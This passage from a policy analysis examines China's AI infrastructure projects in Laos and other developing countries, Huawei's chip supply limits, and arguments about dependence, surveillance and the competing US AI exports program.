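Of the four countries, Laos has the closest ties to China's AI plans. On 23 February 2025, its government and Guangxi, the Chinese region that borders Vietnam, agreed to set up the China-Laos AI Innovation Cooperation Center, the first such platform between China and an ASEAN member. Lingua Sinica's *China and Laos Build AI Innovation Cooperation Center* describes the center as carrying out the 2024 Capacity-Building Plan and reports that Guangxi intends to set up similar centers in other ASEAN countries. Yao lists the Laos center's work as computing infrastructure, a base for developing a Lao-language model, and industry-specific models.

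The national data center was at an earlier stage. In June 2025 the Lao technology ministry and the Phongsavanh Group, a Lao conglomerate, signed a memorandum for a six-month feasibility study of the center and a government data exchange system, according to The Star's *Laos explores national data centre development to drive digital transformation* (2025). A China-Laos joint statement supports national data centers and cloud systems in Laos, according to Yao's summary, but that support is not a loan.

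The most visible result is LaoAI, a language model trained on Lao texts. Little digital text exists in Lao, so general models handle the language poorly, and even a small local model could be useful. Yao reports that LaoAI was officially released in September 2025. A month later, however, a Vientiane Times article carried by The Star, *Laos launches pioneering national AI system to fuel digital economy* (2025), described a Lao national language model as a prototype on trial. According to the article, the Lao company ALO Technology Group leads the project, with the China-ASEAN Information Harbor as its Chinese partner. The two accounts probably concern the same model, in which case the September "release" was closer to a demonstration.

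The National Library, Lao publishers and the National University of Laos are helping to collect texts and prepare school material, which is part of the work that builds skills. But neither account gives the model's cost or the location of the computers that run it, which would show how much of the system Laos controls. The Lao government appears realistic about its position. In its draft AI strategy, it acknowledges shortages of infrastructure, skilled people and data, and puts gradual capacity building ahead of rapid deployment, according to a roundtable report from the National University of Singapore (NUS, 2026).

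### Which projects follow from the 2025 Plan?

Yao presents most of these projects as progress since the 2025 Plan. Dates and stated policy origins give a weaker connection.

| Project | First public step | Stated origin |
|---|---|---|
| Senegal's data center | Loan signed November 2015 | National e-government program |
| ByteDC, Cambodia | Building opened May 2023, cloud launched 2025 | Commercial, in line with Cambodia's digital policy |
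| China-Laos AI center | Agreement signed February 2025 | 2024 Capacity-Building Plan and a 2024 China-ASEAN statement |
| Skyvast, Malaysia | Launched May 2025 | Private |
| Lao national data center | Study agreed June 2025 | Lao digital transformation |
| Lao language model | Presented September or October 2025 | Lao Digital Economy Strategy 2030 |
| China-ASEAN AI Industry Innovation Center | Opened May 2026 | ASEAN-China digital action plan for 2026–2030 |
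| Alibaba Cloud's new regions | Announced September 2026 | Commercial demand |

Five of the eight projects began before July 2025. The China-ASEAN center is the most likely to have resulted from the Plan, since it is recent, intergovernmental and about AI, but ASEAN (2026) credits a regional agreement for it. The Plan may have influenced officials and banks without anyone citing it. On this evidence, item 4 describes work that Chinese companies and regional governments were already doing, and none of the eight projects clearly depended on the Plan.

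Clean power, which comes first in item 4's list, is the hardest part to match with a project. KPL's *Laos Moves Toward AI Future with Green-Powered Infrastructure Project* reports an agreement between Laos's National Data Center and the company Silicon Tech Park for a pilot AI center on clean electricity and a study of an AI economic zone of more than 150 hectares. The idea is sensible because Laos has plentiful hydropower, but both signatories are Lao rather than Chinese. In Brazil, the State Grid Corporation of China uses an AI model to help maintain more than 16,000 kilometers of power lines, but this doesn't provide clean power for AI, which is what item 4 asks for. The green-powered facilities in the 2026 Cooperation Plan would fill this gap if built.

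### How many chips can China export?

China's own shortage of AI chips limits what it can supply. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to study a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centers. They estimated the power of the machines inside from how much heat the rooftop cooling equipment could remove, then used Huawei's chip sales to infer which chips were probably installed. They estimated that the campus has about 113,000 Ascend chips, with the computing capacity of 81,000 of Nvidia's H100s, a widely used older chip. The uncertainty is large, with a 90 percent range from 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate is about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

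Few developing countries could host even the Chinese facility. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts its cost at $6.4 billion and the power of its computing equipment at 170 MW, well over half of Sierra Leone's generating capacity.

US export controls are a main cause of the shortage. They keep Chinese manufacturers from buying the most advanced chipmaking machines and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia. Memory is the tightest limit for now. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and that the gap will narrow to 11 times in 2028 as Chinese production grows.

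Customers in China want more chips than Huawei can make. Liang reported in August that the Ascend 910C, one of Huawei's main AI chips, had sold out there (*Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*, 2026). The following month, Shilov reported that the company had put its plans for foreign sales on hold (*Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, 2026). Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, confirmed that Ascend supply fell far short of domestic demand and that the company had no plan for a full expansion abroad for now, according to Huxiu (*华为AI芯片，不够卖了*, 2026). Quotes for cards with the newer Ascend 950DT rose by 20 to 50 percent in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan each.

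China could get around the shortage by importing American chips. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues for keeping the export controls partly because large imports of Nvidia's H200 would let China build AI data centers around the world that compete with American ones. Washington has allowed limited H200 sales to some Chinese customers since February 2026, but these sales made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue in the quarter to 26 July.

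The shortage rules out large exports more clearly than small ones. According to Cottier and Bye, Huawei had sold about 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026. Supplying 100 countries with one 384-chip CloudMatrix system each would take 38,400 chips, or about 4 percent of that number. At the quoted price for the newer 950DT, 384 cards would cost at least 96 million yuan, excluding servers, networking and a building. That minimum is less than a fifth of Senegal's 2015 loan. A modest program is therefore within China's means, but it would use chips that Chinese customers are waiting for.

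Renting out compute is easier than selling chips for a supplier that has few of them, because the supplier keeps the machines and can move capacity between customers. Huawei scheduled foreign sales of a rented AI cluster service to begin on 30 November 2026, Ma reports, weeks after Xu ruled out a full expansion of chip sales abroad. For the next few years, developing countries will probably find it easier to rent Chinese compute than to buy their own chips.

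## Dependence: what critics say and how defenders answer

Renting Chinese compute means relying on a foreign supplier, as any import does. Reliance becomes dependence when three conditions all hold: leaving the supplier would be expensive or disruptive, the supplier or its government can use this to get something it wants, and there are few alternatives. Without all three, the relationship is ordinary trade, however large or one-sided.

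A ministry locked into a foreign company's cloud is in a weaker position than a buyer of Chinese solar panels. China makes most of the world's solar panels, so buyers have few alternatives, but installed panels keep producing electricity whatever happens to relations with Beijing. A cloud company can raise the price or suspend the account before the ministry has time to switch providers.

Some exposure to foreign suppliers is worth accepting. *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025), by two Accenture executives, treats national control over AI as a matter of degree, since even the United States imports minerals for its chips and China relies on American semiconductor technology. The paper models a country's openness to foreign technology (O) on a scale from 0 to 1. The benefits of openness are g ln(1 + kO), which grow more slowly as O rises, while the harm from exposure is pO, which grows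 steadily. A government that gives both equal weight does best at O = g/p − 1/k. If g is 1 and k is 2, for example, raising p from 1 to 1.5 lowers the best level of openness from 0.5 to about 0.17. If changing suppliers were expensive, p would be higher, so a country that can switch cheaply has reason to buy more from abroad.

### Lock-in

Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China makes the lock-in argument in *Forum*, a set of expert comments on the July 2026 World AI Conference published by DigiChina, a Stanford University project. Schaefer describes WAICO as "a pathway for pushing the Global South onto China's AI stack". Many developing countries can't afford the best American models and are wary of institutions they did not help to build, so a Shanghai-based alternative may attract them. Schaefer thinks the popularity of Chinese open-source tools also gives Beijing a chance to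 "cultivate global dependency".

This would amount to dependence only if customers also found it hard to leave and Beijing could exploit that. Yao, a Chinese source, warns that data migration costs and contract terms can tie users to a cloud platform, and that countries that build on one technology system early often face high switching costs. Yao mainly has Western companies in mind, but the same would apply to Chinese ones.

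Yao answers that Chinese cooperation projects should have no exclusive clauses that make a partner cut ties with other technology systems, and should aim at "capacity co-building" instead of new dependency. This is a Chinese view and advice to the Chinese government, not a description of existing contracts. A buyer would still have to negotiate these terms and the right to export its data in a usable format.

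Open models provide a better reply. Once a developer has downloaded one, the maker can't switch it off, and with suitable software it can run on Nvidia chips as well as Huawei's. Yao reports that Singapore's national AI program built its Southeast Asian model Qwen-SEA-LION-v4 on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, replacing Llama, a model from the American company Meta. A capable team can therefore switch base models, and presumably could switch back. A team in Uganda, a much poorer country, also used Qwen 3 to build Sunflower, which covers 31 Ugandan languages.

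The supply of new open models is less certain. In the DigiChina forum, Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German research institute on China, cites media reports that China may restrict access to some of them. Schaefer mentions speculation that rising training costs will push Chinese companies to close their models, although Xi reaffirmed China's support for open source in July. If either happened, countries would keep the models they already had but could fall behind.

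Dependence is more likely at the lower layers of the stack, in cloud services and chips. Basu (2026), in *China’s Pivot on Global AI*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that Huawei and other Chinese companies hold critical positions in the AI stacks of several Southeast Asian, African and Latin American countries, and that this gives Beijing leverage. Neither Basu nor Schaefer cites a case of Beijing threatening to cut off an AI customer. The nearest precedent comes from other markets, such as rare earths, where The Strategist's *Keep an eye on China’s AI governance offensive* (2026), a commentary from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, accuses China of deliberately creating advantages for itself. There is good evidence that leaving a cloud service is costly, while the claim that Beijing would exploit this is a reasonable inference.

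Item 4's unified computing standard would make it easiest for customers to leave a supplier if suppliers in different countries adopted it. If only Chinese companies did, a customer could move from Huawei to Alibaba. That would help if Huawei raised its prices, but not if Beijing applied political pressure, because Beijing has authority over both companies. A standard from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) would have a better chance of wide adoption, and Chinese organizations are active there. Yao reports that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology led work on several AI standards that the ITU has released. But even with a universal computing standard, a customer would still have to pay to move its data and could still be bound by a long contract.

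### Data access and surveillance

A company that builds or maintains a data center may be able to read the information in it, and the company's home government may be able to demand a copy. Segun and colleagues, researchers and practitioners from Africa, raise this concern about Chinese companies because China's surveillance laws could require these companies to share users' information with the state.

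Their main example is the African Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa. They cite Reuters, which reported in December 2020, based on a memo, that suspected Chinese hackers had stolen footage from the building's cameras. Segun and colleagues also describe a broader accusation that China listened to sensitive conversations through cameras supplied by Huawei and shared the information with Chinese companies operating in Africa. The Chinese government denies the allegations.

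The memo is better evidence that footage was stolen than that Huawei was involved. Hackers can break into cameras of any make, so a theft would not show that Huawei had helped them or left a hidden way in. Even the attribution to China was a suspicion. Basu also refers to backdoors that China has "allegedly" placed in infrastructure abroad, but doesn't describe a case.

Spying is a separate problem from dependence, since a supplier can spy even on a customer that could easily replace it, but dependence would make it harder for the customer to respond. Storing data inside the country only partly protects against spying. Singh and Sengupta distinguish this practice, called data localization, from data sovereignty, which also requires control of the technology that stores and processes the data. The state agency that manages Senegal's Huawei-equipped data center, for example, could reduce the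 risk by holding the encryption keys itself and approving each remote maintenance session. The same precautions make sense with American suppliers, since the US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data that American companies store abroad.

The customer's own government can misuse a system too. Segun and colleagues report that Ugandan police credited facial recognition cameras with helping them arrest more than 836 suspects, while activists worried about the government's human rights record. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) describes a facial recognition system in Buenos Aires that authorities could legally use only to find fugitives. Court-ordered examinations found searches for more than 15,000 people who were not on the fugitive list, and a court ruled the system unconstitutional.

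Such checks are rare. Galdon Clavell and Magaard count fewer than 20 published independent audits of working AI systems across the Global South in ten years. They found no fully published audit in sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean. These audits examine training data, model behavior and effects on people. They would probably miss a backdoor in a server, but they could expose misuse. Galdon Clavell and Magaard want funders to require independent evaluation as a condition of funding. Chinese state banks could set this condition as easily as Western donors, but item 4 contains no such recommendation.

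### Votes and rule-making power

Basu argues that China wants developing countries to support its state-centered approach to governing AI. WAICO would let China build agreement among the members and then coordinate their positions at the UN. China and Zambia already lead a UN group on AI capacity building that includes 80 countries and UN bodies. The Strategist similarly argues that Xi's offers are a way to export norms and technical standards that disregard human and political rights. Basu adds that language models from China might censor subjects such as the right to protest wherever they run. Developers can retrain an open model to discuss these subjects, but only if they notice the gaps and have the skills to fix them.

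China's offer still has appeal, according to Johanna Costigan, DigiChina's editor-at-large. Most countries have no leading AI lab and could be left out of an economy built around AI, so a promise of inclusion probably matters more to them than policymakers in Washington assume. Many have also had little say in existing rules. Yao cites the European Union's AI Act and the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, both led by rich countries. Seeking votes in return for help is ordinary diplomacy, and a country can accept the help without always voting with China.

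Costigan nonetheless doubts that China would put its promises of equality and cultural diversity ahead of its political preferences. Taiwan is developing a language model based on its own government data, its ethnic minorities' languages and traditional Chinese characters, partly to rely less on Chinese models. Costigan finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting that project. Costigan also thinks China's growing economic power makes its claim to be a developing country harder to accept.

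The political results so far are mixed. In May 2026 Basu wrote that developing countries had not backed the institutions China proposed. That judgment is now out of date because WAICO has grown to 38 members, but most of the world's roughly 130 developing countries have not joined, and Schaefer wants to see a broader range of members before concluding that WAICO is gaining traction. Countries that join may not agree on rules either. The Strategist notes that China and Russia proposed a treaty against weapons in outer space in 2008 and revised it in 2014, but few countries supported it, even among those that wanted binding rules.

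### A plan that commits nobody

The Strategist also remarks that China "has never been short on its rhetoric". The complaint fits item 4, which specifies no funder, quantity or deadline. A defender can reply that a general call usually comes before specific programs, and that China followed this one with training pledges and the 2026 Cooperation Plan. Internet Policy Review's *From innovation to deployment*, an opinion article, notes that the 2025 Plan builds on China's domestic policy. It argues that China's emphasis on putting AI to wide use could speed up digital inclusion in the Global South. This is a fair reason to expect more use of AI, but it doesn't answer the complaint about infrastructure, for which the later documents still give no quantities.

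The objection that the plan is empty partly undercuts the objection about lock-in, because a plan that commits nobody to anything can't lock anyone in. Critics who make both arguments therefore have to look for the dependence in company contracts. Item 4 could have helped buyers with those contracts by proposing standard terms on ownership, data and exit. Without such terms, a small government has to negotiate with Huawei or Alibaba using whatever legal and technical expertise it has.

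Item 4 also covers only part of what a country needs to control its own models. In Singh and Sengupta's framework, that control depends partly on data capacity multiplied by computing capacity, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Raising computing capacity from 0.2 to 0.8 increases the product by 0.3 if data capacity is 0.5, but by only 0.06 if data capacity is 0.1. How much a country gains from a new data center may therefore depend on building datasets, which comes under item 12.

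### The American alternative

The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan has openly commercial aims. It says the United States must "drive adoption of American AI systems, computing hardware, and standards throughout the world", in a passage quoted by the Hudson Institute, an American think tank. The main instrument is an export program in which groups of companies offer foreign buyers a complete AI stack with government support.

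A notice from the US Department of Commerce (2026) requires each package to cover hardware, data, models, security and applications. At least 51 percent of the hardware's value should normally be American. Packages can't include Chinese consortium members, subcontractors, local partners or open models. A consortium therefore could not offer Qwen, and it is unclear whether it could offer a model such as Sunflower that a local team had built on Qwen. Buyers can still use Chinese products outside the package. In exceptional cases, a foreign company may supply the main hardware or the models in its own country, which leaves some room for local industry.

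Companies submitted 78 applications, according to the Department of Commerce's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026) reports that the department named the first 33 consortia in November 2026. By then the program's name used "SI", for "Super Intelligence". American diplomats will present the packages from a "menu", and the chosen ones get faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal financing. From 30 November, companies could also seek support for single deals without offering the full stack, which should make it easier for buyers to mix suppliers.

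The American program has a responsible agency, an application process and a route to finance, which item 4 lacks, but it does not guarantee money or an export license. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argue in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that Washington should use the program for economic statecraft instead of approving deals that companies would pursue anyway. China's plan has a similar weakness, since most of the projects associated with it began earlier or had other origins.

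The aims of the American program invite the same objection about dependence. In a press release from the Department of Commerce (2026), White House science adviser Michael Kratsios says the program will cement America's position as the "indispensable engine" of advanced AI for its partners, which implies that they would have no alternative supplier.

Washington has already used its control over chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an export rule issued in November, requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with American parents are exempt if they meet reporting requirements, so a Malaysian company may need a license to equip a data center in Malaysia when an American-owned competitor would not. The Commerce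 Department may also restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. The rule's stated purpose is to protect US national security by keeping computing power from certain foreign companies, but it also makes local ownership of data centers harder in the five countries.

| Condition for dependence | Chinese suppliers | American suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Costly exit | High for cloud services, low for downloaded open models | High for cloud services; most leading models are closed, so customers can't keep a copy |
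| Ability to use that cost | Plausible, but critics cite no case of an AI cutoff | Demonstrated by chip licensing |
| Few alternatives | American services compete, though often at higher prices | Chinese models and cloud services compete, but few rivals can supply the best chips |

On this test, American supply is no safer than Chinese supply, and for advanced chips its risk is better documented. The rivalry helps buyers by giving them an alternative to each supplier, but it would help less if either side made them choose. In *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026), George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group sees WAICO as China's answer to Pax Silica, an American-led framework on AI supply chains. India and the Philippines have joined Pax Silica, so not all developing countries are moving toward China.

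### How developing countries see the choice

Segun and colleagues fault both the United States and China, calling their activities in Africa "something of a digital land grab". Their example of American activity is a $1 billion digital project in Kenya by Microsoft and G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates. They question whose interests such systems serve and whether the systems suit African conditions. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026), another report from Fudan, traces dependence to the concentration of capital and AI models in a few countries and large firms. This reasoning also applies to China, which has many of the leading models.

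Governments have mostly shown that they welcome China's offer by taking part. Ng and Chan report that the leaders of Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand attended Xi's speech in July 2026, and Kazakhstan also signed the WAICO agreement. Some officials have praised particular projects, as President Sall did in Senegal and Deputy Minister Teo did in Malaysia before the retraction. Such statements are weak evidence of what governments think privately, because governments have reasons to be polite to a major lender and trading partner.

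Brazil's position is more independent. According to Yao, President Lula has repeatedly criticized large technology companies' monopoly over AI, and the country's AI plan rejects digital colonialism and seeks domestic computing capacity. Brazil plans to spend 23 billion reais, about $4 billion, over four years. It has also joined WAICO.

The United Arab Emirates, which is much richer than most of the countries item 4 is meant to help, uses both American and Chinese technology. Singh and Sengupta report that it has worked with Microsoft on a sovereign cloud, while one of its universities helped build the K2Think reasoning model on Alibaba's Qwen. Basu finds that developing countries also use Chinese products selectively while remaining open to American and European ones. Mixing suppliers is good protection against dependence for a government with the engineers to run several systems. A poorer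 country may be able to afford only one cloud provider, in which case the exit terms in its first contract matter more.
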